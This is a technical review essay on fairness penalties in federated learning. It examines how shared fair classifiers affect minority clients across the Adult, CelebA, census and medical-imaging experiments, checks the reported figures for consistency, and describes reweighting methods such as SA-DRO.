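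Theory gives a wide range for this advantage. If the features and sex determined every label, a client with an 80/20 mix would lose about 11.8 points by using a shared fair classifier instead of its own. If labels are uncertain and scores are spread as in the five-branch example, the loss would be less than one point. The measured loss was 4.2 points, between these two values. This fits the pooled experiments, where the shift was also closer to complete than the calculation for uncertain labels predicts.

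### Was client 1 mostly female?

The accuracies reported for client 1 do not fit its description as a client with 80% women. According to *A Burden Shared is a Burden Halved* (2021), 1,179 of 10,771 women and 6,662 of 21,790 men in the Adult data earn more than $50,000. A model that predicted a low income for everyone would therefore be correct for 85.1% of the people at such a client. Every model in the table scores lower than that at client 1, including the one client 1 trained alone without a penalty, which reaches only 81.6%. A model trained for accuracy should at least match a constant prediction.

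The figures for the other clients are just as odd. Fairlearn's *GridSearch with Census Data*, a worked example for a fairness software library, trains a logistic regression on Adult without a penalty. It is right about 92.6% of women and 81.5% of men. Applying these rates to the two kinds of client gives almost the reverse of the reported pattern:

| | 80% women | 80% men |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicting a low income | 85.1% | 73.4% |
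| Accuracy at Fairlearn's rates | 90.4% | 83.7% |
| Reported for FedAvg, by the paper's description | 82.5% | 90.3% |

A model with 90.3% accuracy at a client with 80% men would have to classify at least 87.9% of the men correctly, even if it made no mistakes about women. In their pooled experiment, which also had 80% men, Lei and colleagues reached at most 85.1% accuracy. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) also found higher error rates for men than for women on Adult with every model it tested. Its nearest-neighbour estimate puts the lowest achievable error rate between 10% and 19% for men and between 4% and 7% for women.

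The simplest explanation is that client 1 was really 80% men and the others 80% women, perhaps because the codes for sex were swapped. An unusual selection of records could also produce these figures, but only if it considerably changed the base rates or the difficulty of the task. Lei and colleagues have released their code, which should show how the split assigns men and women.

The main result holds under both readings. In each, Client 1 has the opposite mix to the federation as a whole, so it is the minority client, and the differences between its models stay the same.

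The direction of the errors, however, depends on whether client 1 was mostly female or mostly male. If it was mostly female, the penalty would mainly have raised the share of women predicted to have a high income. If it was mostly male, women made up 65% of the federation, and the penalty would mainly have lowered the share of men predicted to have a high income. A lender that used these predictions to approve loans would approve more of client 1's customers in the first case and fewer in the second.

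The reading also affects how useful the penalised model looks. Predicting a low income for everyone satisfies parity exactly. This rule would beat the penalised global model by 10 points if client 1 is 80% women, but would trail it by 1.4 points if client 1 is 80% men. Even in the second case, the client would gain almost nothing from a trained classifier.

If client 1 was mostly male, it would be both the minority client and the one whose incomes are harder to predict, so the experiment also mixes two possible causes. When training alone, client 1 lost 2.6 points to the KDE penalty, compared with 0.8 at the others, although the simple theory predicts equal losses for clients with mirror-image mixes. Subtracting the loss each client has when training alone corrects for some, but perhaps not all, of this asymmetry. A second run with the sexes exchanged would help separate the two causes.

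### The larger loss on CelebA

In a table in the appendix, Lei and colleagues report accuracy and parity gap for a similar experiment with five clients on CelebA, again with sex as the label and hair colour as the sensitive attribute.

| Training | Client 1 | Clients 2–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Federated, no penalty | 94.8% (0.380) | 94.3% (0.419) |
| Federated, KDE | 65.6% (0.088) | 88.8% (0.060) |
| Federated, FACL | 67.0% (0.068) | 88.5% (0.054) |
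| Alone, no penalty | 91.8% (0.374) | 90.3% (0.396) |
| Alone, KDE | 69.7% (0.055) | 87.6% (0.043) |
| Alone, FACL | 69.1% (0.067) | 87.5% (0.050) |

Client 1's accuracy fell by 29.2 points with the KDE penalty, nearly four times as much as on Adult. Most of this loss came from the penalty itself, since accuracy fell by 22.1 points even when client 1 trained alone. Sharing accounts for the other 7.1 points, compared with 2.8 points at the other clients. With FACL, sharing accounts for 5.1 points at client 1 and 3.0 points at the others. Sharing a fair classifier therefore lowered client 1's accuracy by about 2 to 4 points more than it lowered the other clients' accuracy.

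The loss from training alone is hard to explain. Client 1's own unpenalised model had a parity gap of 0.374. If one hair-colour group made up 20% of its photographs, the same imbalance as on Adult, Client 1 could have closed the gap by changing 37.4% of the predictions for that group, or 7.5% of all its predictions. That would have lowered its accuracy by at most 7.5 points, but its accuracy fell by about three times as much. Even with two groups of equal size, the necessary loss would be at most 18.7 points.

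This calculation assumes that the model can recognise hair colour, which is visible in most photographs. The KDE and FACL results are similar, so the problem is probably not specific to one penalty. It could lie in the training procedure or in client 1's data. Whatever the cause, the largest loss in the paper is weaker evidence for the effect than the loss on Adult.

### Five clients in pFedFair

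Lei and colleagues report the second set of measurements in *pFedFair*. Its Adult split is the one in the five-branch example, with client 1 mostly male and the others mostly female. Here the results fit the description. Plain FedAvg is 85.1% accurate at client 1, which is closer to the 83.3% that Fairlearn's rates would give for a client that is five sixths men than to the 90.7% they would give for one that is five sixths women.

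The KDE penalty lowered the global model's accuracy on Adult by 3.2 points at client 1 and by 0.5 to 1.6 points at the others. Client 1 was expected to lose the most, but the difference is much smaller than in the 2024 experiment, even though client 1's mix is slightly more lopsided here. One likely reason is that the penalty closed less of the parity gap, which was still 0.104 at client 1, compared with 0.022 in 2024.

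The text of *pFedFair* goes further and describes "significant performance drops" relative to fair models that clients train alone. Its results for client 1 give only partial support:

| Client 1 | Penalised global model | Trained alone with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, accuracy | 81.9% | 81.9% |
| Adult, parity gap | 0.104 | 0.037 |
| COMPAS, accuracy | 63.8% | 63.0% |

On Adult, the global model is as accurate as the model client 1 trains alone, but its parity gap is almost three times as large. In the 2024 experiment on Adult, client 1 lost 7.7 points of accuracy while its gap narrowed by 0.186. At the same rate, narrowing the *pFedFair* global model's gap to 0.037 would lower its accuracy by roughly 2.8 points. That would make it noticeably less accurate than the model client 1 trains alone, but the figure is extrapolated from one experiment to another, not measured.

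On COMPAS, the global model is 0.8 points more accurate than client 1's own fair model, the opposite of what the text claims. Client 1 also does not stand out in the comparison between the penalised model and plain FedAvg. The missing pattern is only weak evidence against the theory, because COMPAS labels are so hard to predict that changing a borderline prediction reduces accuracy only slightly. The expected loss is therefore small and hard to detect.

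The COMPAS dataset is also small. The counts for individual clients add up to 2,500 and 1,000 records, but the paper states totals of 2,100 and 900. If the second figure in each pair is the number of test records, each client has at most about 200, and an accuracy near 64% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. A difference of 0.8 points in either direction would then be weak evidence of a real change.

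Accuracy is not very informative at clients 2–5 on Adult either. Always predicting a low income would be correct for 85.8% of the people there, which is close to the accuracy of the fair models these clients trained alone. Accuracy therefore barely distinguishes a fair model at these clients from one that ignores the applicant. At client 1, the constant prediction would be correct for only 72.7%, so the client's 81.9% accuracy reflects real predictive ability.

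*pFedFair* also plots the groups' negative prediction rates, which reflect the mechanism more directly than accuracy does, but it doesn't print the values. With women in the majority on Adult, a shift toward the majority would raise the men's negative rate and leave the women's almost constant. Printed rates for each client would show how complete the shift was, as the 2024 paper's table does for pooled data.

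The paper includes larger experiments with 20 and 50 clients, but their tables compare other training methods and leave out the penalised global model, so they don't show whether the loss at minority clients persists in a larger federation. As in the 2024 paper, there are no error bars.

### Evidence from other research groups

Lei led both papers, and their author lists overlap. No other group appears to have repeated either experiment. Both also use the same kind of constructed split, with one client opposed to several nearly identical ones. This split suits the theory because dividing records only by sex should leave men with similar features at every client, and likewise women. But two such closely related experiments are much less informative than two independent ones with different designs.

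Several other groups have built federations that would make a replication easy. Ezzeldin and colleagues split Adult and COMPAS among five clients, drawing each client's share of men and women from a Dirichlet distribution, with a single parameter controlling how uneven the shares are. They also ran an experiment on Adult in which each client had only men or only women, the case in which theory predicts the largest loss from sharing. However, they do not break down their main results by client.

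Hamman and Dutta, in *Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (2023), varied the share of women at a client in the Adult dataset to study how local and global disparity relate. *FedFACT* reports accuracy, global fairness and the fairness of the worst client, but does not compare its method with the one in *pFedFair*. Experiments like these would test the effect if they reported each client's accuracy alongside its group shares.

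The closest independent experiment, in *Addressing Algorithmic Disparity and Performance Inconsistency in Federated Learning* (2021), divides the Adult dataset between two clients, one with people who have a doctorate and one with people who don't. It measures accuracy and parity at each client, with race as the sensitive attribute. FedAvg with a fairness penalty kept both parity gaps within 0.05 but did not meet a stricter limit of 0.01.

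This experiment shows that a single penalty can fail to produce parity at every client, but it does not isolate the effect of group shares. People with doctorates differ from everyone else in income and occupation as well as racial composition, so income or occupation could account for any difference in accuracy between the clients. A closer replication would vary only the group shares, swap the majority and minority groups, and repeat the training with different random splits.

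### Whether the minority client should take part

Clients usually join a federation to get a better model than they could train alone. That benefit can be calculated from the 2024 results, in percentage points, as the federated model's accuracy minus that of the client's own model under the same penalty.

| | No penalty | KDE | FACL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, client 1 | +0.9 | −4.2 | −4.6 |
| Adult, clients 2–4 | +1.3 | +1.7 | +1.1 |
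| CelebA, client 1 | +3.0 | −4.1 | −2.1 |
| CelebA, clients 2–5 | +4.0 | +1.2 | +1.0 |

Without a penalty, every kind of client benefits from joining. On both datasets, adding the penalty makes client 1 worse off than if it had trained alone, while the other clients still benefit. Lei and colleagues conclude that minority clients may have little incentive to take part. This follows if the client cares about accuracy and can leave, as an independent bank or hospital often could. A branch of the hiring company probably could not leave, so the company would have to decide whether the loss was acceptable.

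The client's loss from joining the federation also depends on whether it would have to satisfy parity outside it. If so, the relevant comparison on Adult is its own fair model, at 79.0%, and it loses 4.2 points by joining. If not, the comparison is its own unpenalised model, at 81.6%, and the loss is 6.8 points.

In the *pFedFair* experiment on Adult, client 1's local model and the global model show no meaningful difference in accuracy, but the local model has a smaller parity gap. If a regulator required a gap below 0.05, client 1 could use its local model but not the global one. On COMPAS, the point estimate favours joining the federation, though the difference is well within sampling error.

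Whether a client benefits from the federation also depends on how much local data it has. On Adult, 3,000 records were enough for client 1 to come within a point of the unpenalised global model, so it had little to gain from other clients' data, and it lost 5.1 points by sharing the fair classifier. A client with the same mix of men and women but far fewer records might gain more than that from the federation and have good reason to stay. Any client can check this by training a fair model alone and comparing it with the global model on records that neither has seen.

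If client 1 left the Adult federation, the remaining clients would lose a quarter of the training data, but their shared model would fit their combined data at least as well. The reported average accuracy would also rise, since with the KDE penalty it is 86.1% across all four clients and 89.9% across clients 2–4. The federation could therefore appear to perform better even if nobody's predictions improved.

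When one minority client leaves, the loss can also grow for those that stay. Suppose a federation has five branches of equal size, two with five men for every woman and three with the opposite mix. Labels are uncertain, as in the earlier calculation, and the original positive rates are 30% for men and 10% for women. The best shared rate is 18.7%, and each mostly male branch loses 0.64 points compared with using its own fair classifier. If one of them leaves, the shared rate falls to 16.7% and the other's loss rises to 1.0 point. The other branch might then leave too, even if it had been willing to stay before.

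A federation can address the loss without the client leaving. On Adult, the group-reweighted training proposed in the 2024 paper brought client 1 to 79.3%, about what it reached by training alone. The federation can also let clients adapt the shared model to their own data.

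## When client disparities appear in naturally divided data

Lei and colleagues built the federations in which client 1 lost accuracy, combining one client with several that had the opposite mix. Other datasets are already divided, for example by state or hospital. Shared models often produce disparities between such clients too, but a fairness penalty is usually not the cause.

A parity penalty narrows the gap between groups but lowers accuracy for minority clients. Training without the penalty can raise accuracy for almost every client while widening the gap between groups at most of them.

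### Fifty-one clients without a penalty

In *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, Chang and Shokri (2023) used American Community Survey data, with the 50 states and Puerto Rico as clients. Each client had 1,000 training records and 2,000 test records. The tasks were to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, has public health insurance or has a job. Chang and Shokri trained small neural networks in three ways: at each client alone, on all the records pooled, and with FedAvg. They did not use a fairness penalty.

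The table gives the parity gap on each client's own test records, averaged over the clients and five runs.

| Task and attribute | Alone | Pooled | FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, sex | 0.167 | 0.203 | 0.217 |
| Income, race | 0.321 | 0.307 | 0.322 |
| Health coverage, sex | 0.019 | 0.015 | 0.013 |
| Health coverage, race | 0.108 | 0.079 | 0.072 |
| Employment, sex | 0.054 | 0.040 | 0.038 |
| Employment, race | 0.287 | 0.240 | 0.241 |

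FedAvg raised average accuracy on all three tasks, by 2.6 to 6.4 points. It clearly widened the parity gap only for income and sex, and the gaps narrowed on health coverage and employment.

The paper's abstract makes the broader claim that federated learning produces more bias than training on the pooled data. This holds for the income task, but on health coverage FedAvg had slightly smaller gaps than pooled training. Even for income and sex, pooling alone accounts for 0.036 of the 0.050 increase, so most of the harm comes from sharing one model. Only the remaining 0.014 comes from the way FedAvg trains it.

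One likely reason for the narrower gaps is that a model trained on only 1,000 records picks up accidental differences between groups, which tend to cancel out when 51 clients train together. The income difference between men and women, by contrast, appears in the labels across the country. More data does not remove it, and a more accurate model may reproduce more of it.

Some of the gaps are also hard to measure. If half of a client's test records are for women, a model with exact parity would still show an average gap of 0.01 to 0.02 between the sexes through sampling alone. The health-coverage gaps for sex are no larger than that. The racial gaps are even noisier, because they compare the highest and lowest rates among nine groups.

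Differences between clients may also matter. Chang and Shokri found that group shares varied between states in the income data but were similar in the other two datasets. Alharbi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Questionable Fairness in Federated Learning*, also attribute unfairness in shared models to differences between clients' data. However, such differences are not always necessary for unfairness to arise. When Chang and Shokri divided CelebA photographs among clients at random, the equalized-odds gap was 0.219 for models trained alone, 0.222 for the pooled model and 0.264 for FedAvg.

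Switching to another federated algorithm did not help much on the income task. Four alternatives to FedAvg gave almost the same gap between men and women, from 0.218 to 0.220. A fifth, Scaffold, reduced the gap to 0.077, but its accuracy of 69.5% was lower than clients reached by training alone.

### How bias spreads between clients

Chang and Shokri measure a client's bias by the gap of the model it trains alone. They then track the global model through each training round on the income task. Local training narrows the model's gap at the least biased client and widens it at the most biased one, while averaging with the other clients has the opposite effect in each case. Each client's training moves the model's gap toward the one its own data produce, and averaging gives a gap in between.

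This is why joining makes less biased clients worse off. If the shared model had a gap of 0.22 for every client, a client that could have had a gap of 0.10 alone would be worse off by 0.12, while one that would have had a gap of 0.30 would be better off by 0.08. Chang and Shokri find a strong correlation between a client's bias and how much it benefits from joining.

That correlation is weak evidence that bias spreads, though. The improvement is the client's bias minus the shared model's gap, so the bias is on both sides of the comparison. If the shared model had the same gap at every client, the correlation would be perfect whatever caused the gap.

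A second measurement is more informative. In every round, Chang and Shokri recompute the average without client $i$ and see how the gap at client $j$ changes. Adding up the changes gives the influence of client $i$ on client $j$:

$$I_{i,j} \;=\; \sum_t \big[\Delta(\theta_{t,-i},\, D_j) - \Delta(\theta_t,\, D_j)\big] .$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the global model after round $t$, $\theta_{t,-i}$ is the same average without client $i$'s update, and $\Delta(\theta, D_j)$ is the gap of model $\theta$ on client $j$'s data. A positive value means client $i$'s updates narrowed the gap at client $j$.

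Less biased clients mostly had a positive influence on others, while more biased clients mostly had a negative one. The effect of the most biased clients kept accumulating throughout training. But the calculation removes a client from one average at a time and does not retrain the model without it, so it does not measure how fair the final model would be if that client had never joined.

### The weights that carry the bias

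Sex is one of the inputs in these experiments, and 104 of the network's 1,792 parameters (about 6%) apply directly to it. Local training at biased clients makes these weights larger relative to the rest of the first layer, and averaging passes the increase on to every client.

Chang and Shokri tested the role of these weights by changing them in the finished model:

| Change to the 104 weights | Parity gap | Accuracy |
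|---|---|---|
| None | 0.217 | 78.5% |
| Multiplied by 0.1 | 0.067 | 77.9% |
| Multiplied by 10 | 0.78 | 67% |

Scaling the other first-layer weights had little effect on the gap.

Multiplying the weights by 0.1 almost removes sex as an input, so the smaller gap is unsurprising. In an attribute-blind model, features that correlate with sex could introduce the same bias through many more weights. Chang and Shokri leave that case to future work.

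Chang and Shokri also tried a fairness method on the same 51 clients. It gives each combination of group and label its own weight in the training loss, calculated from each client's data. Reweighting by sex reduced the average gap between men and women from 0.217 to 0.080, and accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 78.1%. The gap between racial groups stayed at about 0.32. They report that the model performed better for women and worse for men, but they do not give accuracy by client.

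### Twenty clients with a fairness method

Corbucci and colleagues tested federations that use a fairness method. They took 20 of the 51 clients, with up to 20,000 training records each, and predicted income and employment. The parity gap was larger for sex in ten clients and for marital status in the other ten. Some of these gaps were already in the data, but the researchers created or enlarged others by removing records, so part of the bias is artificial even though the division by state is natural.

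The models did not use sex, marital status or race as inputs. In each run, the federation tried to reduce the gap for either sex or marital status, using one of three methods:

- PUFFLE uses a parity penalty that each client computes on its own records.
- Reweighing changes the weights of training records according to group and label, as in Chang and Shokri's test.
- FedMinMax normally minimises the loss of the group for which the model performs worst. Corbucci and colleagues adapted it to demographic parity.

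Compared with fair models that the clients trained alone, federated training reduced the fairness gap for only some clients, and more clients gained accuracy than fairness. On the income task, Vermont had a smaller gap for sex in every comparison, and Vermont, Utah, South Dakota and Wyoming had a smaller gap for marital status in every comparison. With FedMinMax, Utah, South Dakota and Wyoming also gained accuracy.

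Vermont, South Dakota and Wyoming are among the least populous states, so they may have gained because they had less data of their own. Corbucci and colleagues do not test this explanation. They recommend that clients always compare joining the federation with training a fair model locally, which reduced the gaps more for most clients.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of sharing a model, because the local models were logistic regressions trained with a different fairness method, exponentiated gradient reduction. A smaller gap in a local model could therefore be due to the method. The experiments by Lei and colleagues on Adult isolate the effect better, because they used the same penalty for local and federated training.

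Clients could be worse off when the federation targeted a different disparity from their own. Clients with a large gap for sex often ended up with a wider one when the federation targeted marital status, compared with a local model without any fairness method. This also happened to clients with a large gap for marital status when the federation targeted sex. With PUFFLE, however, clients with a large gap for sex gained more from a federation that targeted marital status than from one that targeted sex. Corbucci and colleagues suspect that the relationship between the two attributes explains this, but they have not confirmed it.

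They also split the clients into two clusters, one for each attribute, and trained a separate model for each. On the income task, the gaps in both clusters were narrower than in a single federation, but accuracy was slightly lower. On employment, the cluster that targeted sex improved, but the one that targeted marital status did not reduce its gap for marital status. Clustering also requires clients to reveal sensitive statistics about their data and the server to train several models.

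Sex is a poor attribute for testing the shift toward the majority group with data from US states. Men and women each make up about half of every state's population, so no client has a very lopsided mix. If a minority client has 52% men, and the base rates are 0.30 for men and 0.10 for women, it would lose only 0.8 points by sharing a fair classifier, according to the bound in *pFedFair*. A federation of states could therefore show almost no loss from a fairness penalty based on sex even if the theory is correct.

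### Clients with different disadvantaged groups

Corbucci and colleagues leave open what happens when clients are biased with respect to the same attribute but toward different groups. They give the example of hospitals that want a model to be fair by race. If most have data biased toward one racial group, their needs could dominate the shared objective, and a hospital with a different bias might not benefit. This example is closer to a minority client's situation than a conflict between sex and marital status is.

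*FeDa4Fair* (Heilmann, Corbucci and colleagues, 2025) provides datasets and software for studying this case, which it calls value bias. In its main dataset, the clients are again the 50 states and Puerto Rico, and the task is to predict income. The researchers measured how much the positive rate of each of five racial groups differed from that of everyone else. In models trained locally, the group with the largest difference was Alaska Native or American Indian at 16 clients, African American at 9, Asian at 2 and "others" at 24. To strengthen weak differences, the researchers removed records at 12 clients.

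After federated training, small groups, especially "others", more often had the largest difference. This change was greater with PUFFLE than with FedAvg, and greater still with Reweighing. The overall racial gap still improved slightly, so a summary figure for race could hide the shift of the largest difference to a smaller group.

In the income experiments, both fairness methods targeted sex, even when the clients' biases concerned race. The results therefore show what happens to racial gaps when the fairness method targets sex, and they do not test a race penalty.

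The measure also ignores the direction of a difference, so the group with the largest difference may get more positive predictions than others. The rates of small groups vary more by chance, so if a shared model reduces the differences for large groups, small groups will more often have the largest remaining difference, even if the model treats them no worse than before.

Heilmann and colleagues also removed records at 31 of the 51 clients to build a dataset in which some clients have a larger gap for sex and others for race. FedAvg widened both gaps at most clients compared with local models. PUFFLE, with sex as its target, narrowed the gap for sex at every client. The racial gap with PUFFLE was generally smaller than with FedAvg but larger than with the local models. The local models had no fairness method, so the comparison does not show whether clients could have done as well by training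 a fair model on their own.

The same census data would allow a more direct test of the majority shift if the fairness penalty applied to race. White people are the largest group in almost every state but not in Hawaii, so Hawaii would be a minority client without anyone removing or rearranging records. Researchers could compare accuracy in Hawaii under a shared model with a race penalty and under Hawaii's own fair model. The result would need careful interpretation, because the theory assumes that each group has the same base rate at every client, and incomes within a racial group differ between states. Neither Corbucci and colleagues nor Heilmann and colleagues report this comparison.

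### The cost of fairness as clients diverge

Duan and colleagues divided about 10,000 images of skin lesions, with four possible diagnoses, among five clients by patients' age. They then set the share of women at each client in three ways and calculated how much accuracy the federation would lose by reducing both the local and the global gap between the sexes from 0.3 to 0.05.

| Share of women at the five clients | Loss from reducing both gaps | Loss from reducing the global gap when the local gap is already at most 0.05 |
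|---|---|---|
| 40% at each | 5.5% | 0% |
| 20%, 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% | 7.9% | 0.4% |
| 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% | 8.1% | 2.5% |

The losses in the table are percentages of accuracy, not percentage points. The total loss rises as the clients diverge, mostly between the first two rows. The last column is more informative, as it shows the extra loss from global fairness beyond that from local fairness. This extra loss is zero when every client has the same share of women and 2.5% when the shares range from 10% to 90%.

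This resembles the earlier five-branch example, in which separate classifiers could satisfy local parity with little loss until the company also required global parity. But the experiment uses equalized odds instead of parity, and its method adjusts predictions after training and may use a different rule for each client and sex. The figures therefore measure the loss from meeting both the local and global requirements, not the loss from sharing a single classifier.

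Another of their experiments uses data divided naturally by state. They predicted public health insurance coverage in the 50 states and compared white people with everyone else, using equal opportunity as the fairness criterion.

| Requirement | Average gap within clients | Global gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (FedAvg) | 0.103 | 0.062 | 77.8% |
| Global fairness only | 0.163 | 0.001 | 76.6% |
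| Local fairness only | 0.048 | 0.020 | 76.5% |
| Both | 0.041 | 0.001 | 76.4% |

Requiring only global fairness almost eliminated the gap across the country but widened the average gap within states by more than half. A fairness intervention can therefore make a naturally divided federation less fair for the people its clients serve. The wider gap within states was avoidable here, because meeting both global and local fairness requirements reduced accuracy by only 0.2 points more than meeting the global one alone.

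This side effect depends on the data. On Adult and the skin images, requiring global fairness also narrowed the average local gap, though by less than requiring local fairness did. The accuracies are again for the whole federation, not individual states.

### Hospitals and medical images

Hospitals are another kind of natural client. Chang and Shokri tested four medical centres that had each contributed at least 1,900 images of skin lesions. They gave each centre 1,500 training images and again used no fairness penalty. The gap in this table is the difference in accuracy between men and women, in percentage points.

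| Centre | Accuracy, alone | Accuracy, pooled | Accuracy, FedAvg | Gap, alone | Gap, FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.8% | 67.2% | 54.6% | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 97.2% | 97.3% | 90.8% | 1.3 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 77.0% | 78.2% | 70.2% | 6.0 | 13.0 |
| 4 | 71.7% | 72.5% | 53.6% | 1.9 | 6.6 |

With FedAvg, all four centres lost accuracy and had a wider gap between the sexes. Pooled training did not reduce accuracy at any centre, so one model could serve all of them, and the problem was the federated training. Chang and Shokri suggest that the local models drifted apart between averaging rounds, and FedAvg's accuracy varied by more than 10 points between runs. A group disparity in a federated model can therefore result from poor training, which a fairness penalty would not fix.

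*FairFedMed* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports results by both client and demographic group, which is unusual in this area. Its eye dataset, used for glaucoma detection, contains scans of 16,681 patients from one hospital in Massachusetts. The researchers divided these patients into three simulated sites with slightly different demographics. The chest dataset combines 10,000 X-rays from each of two real collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. The researchers selected the X-rays so that 40.5% of each set showed disease, which removes one difference that real hospitals would have.

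They also propose a training method, FairLoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a pretrained image model. Part of each matrix is specific to a demographic group. The method does not penalise differences between groups. Their main measure is the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random patient with the disease higher than a random patient without it.

At the MIMIC-CXR site, a federated model trained with an existing method, PromptFL, had an AUC of 81.7% for white patients and 70.9% for Black patients. With FairLoRA, the figures were 85.6% and 82.3%. The gap shrank from 10.8 points to 3.3 and AUC rose for both groups, so improving predictions for a disadvantaged group does not always require making them worse for another.

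On the eye data, Li and colleagues compared federated FairLoRA with the same method trained at each site alone. Federation improved the AUC by an average of 1 to 3 points, with gains for the demographic groups as well. But these sites were similar by design, so the result provides little evidence about how federation affects a client whose patients differ greatly from those at other sites. Li and colleagues do not report the same comparison for the two chest collections, where it would be more informative.

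The AUC can also miss the kind of shift that a parity penalty causes, because it depends only on how the model ranks patients, not on how many it classifies as ill. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models and found that none had a significant racial difference in AUC within either of two hospitals. But at one hospital, 107 of the models had significantly different false positive rates by race, with a median difference of 12 percentage points. At the other, 54 models did, with a median of 6 points. These models were not federated, but the distinction between ranking and classification applies to federated models too. Li and colleagues also report the parity gap, though they consider an AUC-based measure more reliable for comparing several groups.

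Federation can be most useful to small hospitals. *Federated Proximal Optimization for Privacy-Preserving Heart Disease Prediction* (2026) simulated a federation of four hospitals without a fairness penalty. It used FedProx, a variant of FedAvg that discourages local models from moving far from the global one. Accuracy rose at every hospital compared with local training:

| Hospital | Patients | Gain in accuracy |
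|---|---|---|
| Cleveland | 242 | 3.8 points |
| Hungary | 205 | 6.5 points |
| VA Long Beach | 160 | 9.5 points |
| Switzerland | 98 | 8.4 points |

The two smallest hospitals gained the most, but the samples are small. Even if the researchers had tested the Swiss model on all 98 patients, an accuracy near 80% would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The table also does not show whether groups such as men and women benefited equally. Small clients do not always gain the most. *Loss Gap Parity for Fairness in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) notes that FedAvg often favours clients with larger datasets, so disparities between clients can arise without a fairness penalty.

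Medical studies also tend to report only averages. *MedFL-Stress* (2026), a study of brain tumour scans, found that papers on federated medical imaging almost never use results from the worst-performing hospital as a main measure. It describes a case in which a single site accounted for most of a large performance gap between hospitals.

None of these studies reports errors by group and client for a deployed federated system. Li and colleagues plan to test their method in a real deployment, but their published results come from existing datasets. Heilmann and colleagues call real federated datasets with conflicting biases "exceedingly rare", so they created their own.

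### Conditions for harm and benefit

Whether a shared model helps or harms a client depends on how much data the client has, where its bias comes from and what the fairness method targets.

| Condition | Effect | Fairness method | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little local data, similar clients | Higher accuracy and narrower gaps | None | Health coverage and employment, Chang and Shokri |
| A group difference in the labels, less similar clients | Higher accuracy, but a wider gap at most clients | None | Income and sex, Chang and Shokri |
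| Unstable federated training | Lower accuracy and wider gaps | None | Skin images, Chang and Shokri |
| The federation targets a different attribute from the client's own problem | Often a wider gap for the client, with exceptions | Penalty, reweighting or FedMinMax | Corbucci and colleagues |
| Clients form clusters by attribute | Narrower gaps in three of four clusters | The same three methods | Corbucci and colleagues |
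| Only global fairness required | A wider average gap within states on one task, narrower local gaps on two other datasets | Adjustment after training | Duan and colleagues |

Most of the harm in these studies is a wider gap between groups, whereas the theory of the majority shift predicts lower accuracy at minority clients. To measure that drop in accuracy, an experiment needs a parity penalty, clients with clearly different majority groups, and each client's accuracy under both shared and local fair models. None of the experiments on naturally divided data has all three, so the direct evidence for the drop still comes from the splits that Lei and colleagues constructed.

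## Training methods that reduce the shift

A minority client loses accuracy because another group has more than half of the training weight and because every client uses the same classifier. SA-DRO and EAGLE change the weights but keep a single model. The other methods below give each client, or each cluster of similar clients, a model suited to its own mix of groups.

### Reweighting the groups

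Lei and colleagues proposed SA-DRO (sensitive attribute-based distributionally robust optimization) in the same 2024 paper as their theorem. Ordinary training weights each group by its share of the data. SA-DRO instead trains for the least favourable weights within a set distance of the real shares:

$$\min_f \;\; \max_{q:\; d(q,\pi)\,\le\,\tau} \;\; \sum_s q_s\, L_s(f) \;+\; \lambda\,\rho(\hat Y, S).$$

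Here $\pi_s$ is the share of group $s$, $L_s$ is its average loss and $q_s$ is its weight in training. The distance $d$ is the chi-squared divergence in the experiments, and $\tau$ is the largest distance allowed. Training works as follows:

1. Set the weights equal to the groups' real shares.
2. Take a gradient step on the model to lower the weighted loss plus the penalty.
3. Take a gradient step on the weights in the opposite direction, which raises the weight of the group with the higher average loss.
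4. If the weights are now too far from the real shares, move them back to the nearest permitted values.
5. Repeat from step 2.

In the hiring example with 800 men and 200 women, the common rate of 0.30 gives women an error rate of 20% and men none, so step 3 moves weight to the women. If $\tau$ is too small for the women to reach half of the weight, the men still determine the common rate, which stays at 0.30. If the women can reach half, the best common rate drops to 0.20, where both groups have an error rate of 10%. With the chi-squared divergence, this change happens at $\tau = 0.56$.

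In the pooled experiments on COMPAS and Adult, SA-DRO moved both groups close to the midpoint of their original negative rates.

| Dataset and penalty | Midpoint of the original rates | Majority, penalty only → SA-DRO | Minority, penalty only → SA-DRO | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, KDE | 60.4% | 46.3% → 61.6% | 49.0% → 62.5% | 66.8% → 66.0% |
| COMPAS, RFI | 60.8% | 48.1% → 59.3% | 50.2% → 61.0% | 66.4% → 65.4% |
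| Adult, KDE | 83.2% | 75.0% → 83.4% | 77.3% → 84.6% | 83.2% → 82.5% |
| Adult, RFI | 77.8% | 67.9% → 76.2% | 69.8% → 78.3% | 80.6% → 80.1% |

Accuracy falls by at most one percentage point, but many individual decisions change. On COMPAS with the KDE penalty, the share predicted to reoffend falls from about half to less than 40% in both groups. On Adult, a lender using the predictions would approve 16.6% of men instead of 25.0%, and 15.4% of women instead of 22.7%.

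The printed objective does not fully explain these results. The experiments replace the limit $\tau$ with a penalty of 0.9 times the distance. With that coefficient, an 80/20 split would reach equal weights only if the two groups' average losses differed by more than 2, and even a coin-toss guess has a log loss of only 0.69. Lei and colleagues write that their coefficient covers the range from the original shares to equal shares, so their code may push the weights toward equality more directly than the formula does. Equal weights would produce roughly these midpoints when labels are uncertain.

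The printed algorithm also needs checking before anyone reimplements the method, because it multiplies each record's loss by $q_s$ without dividing by the group's share. In an 80/20 split, men already have four times as many records as women, so they would start with 94% of the weight instead of 80%.

### SA-DRO in a federation

In the four-client experiment on Adult, SA-DRO with the KDE penalty raised client 1's accuracy from 74.8% to 79.3%, close to the 79.0% the client reached by training alone. Its parity gap widened from 0.022 to 0.041. This 0.019 increase involves only about 2% of one group's predictions, so it cannot account for the 4.5-point gain in accuracy.

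| Dataset and penalty | Client 1, penalty only → SA-DRO | Client 1, fair model trained alone | Other clients, penalty only → SA-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, KDE | 74.8% → 79.3% | 79.0% | 89.9% → 89.6% |
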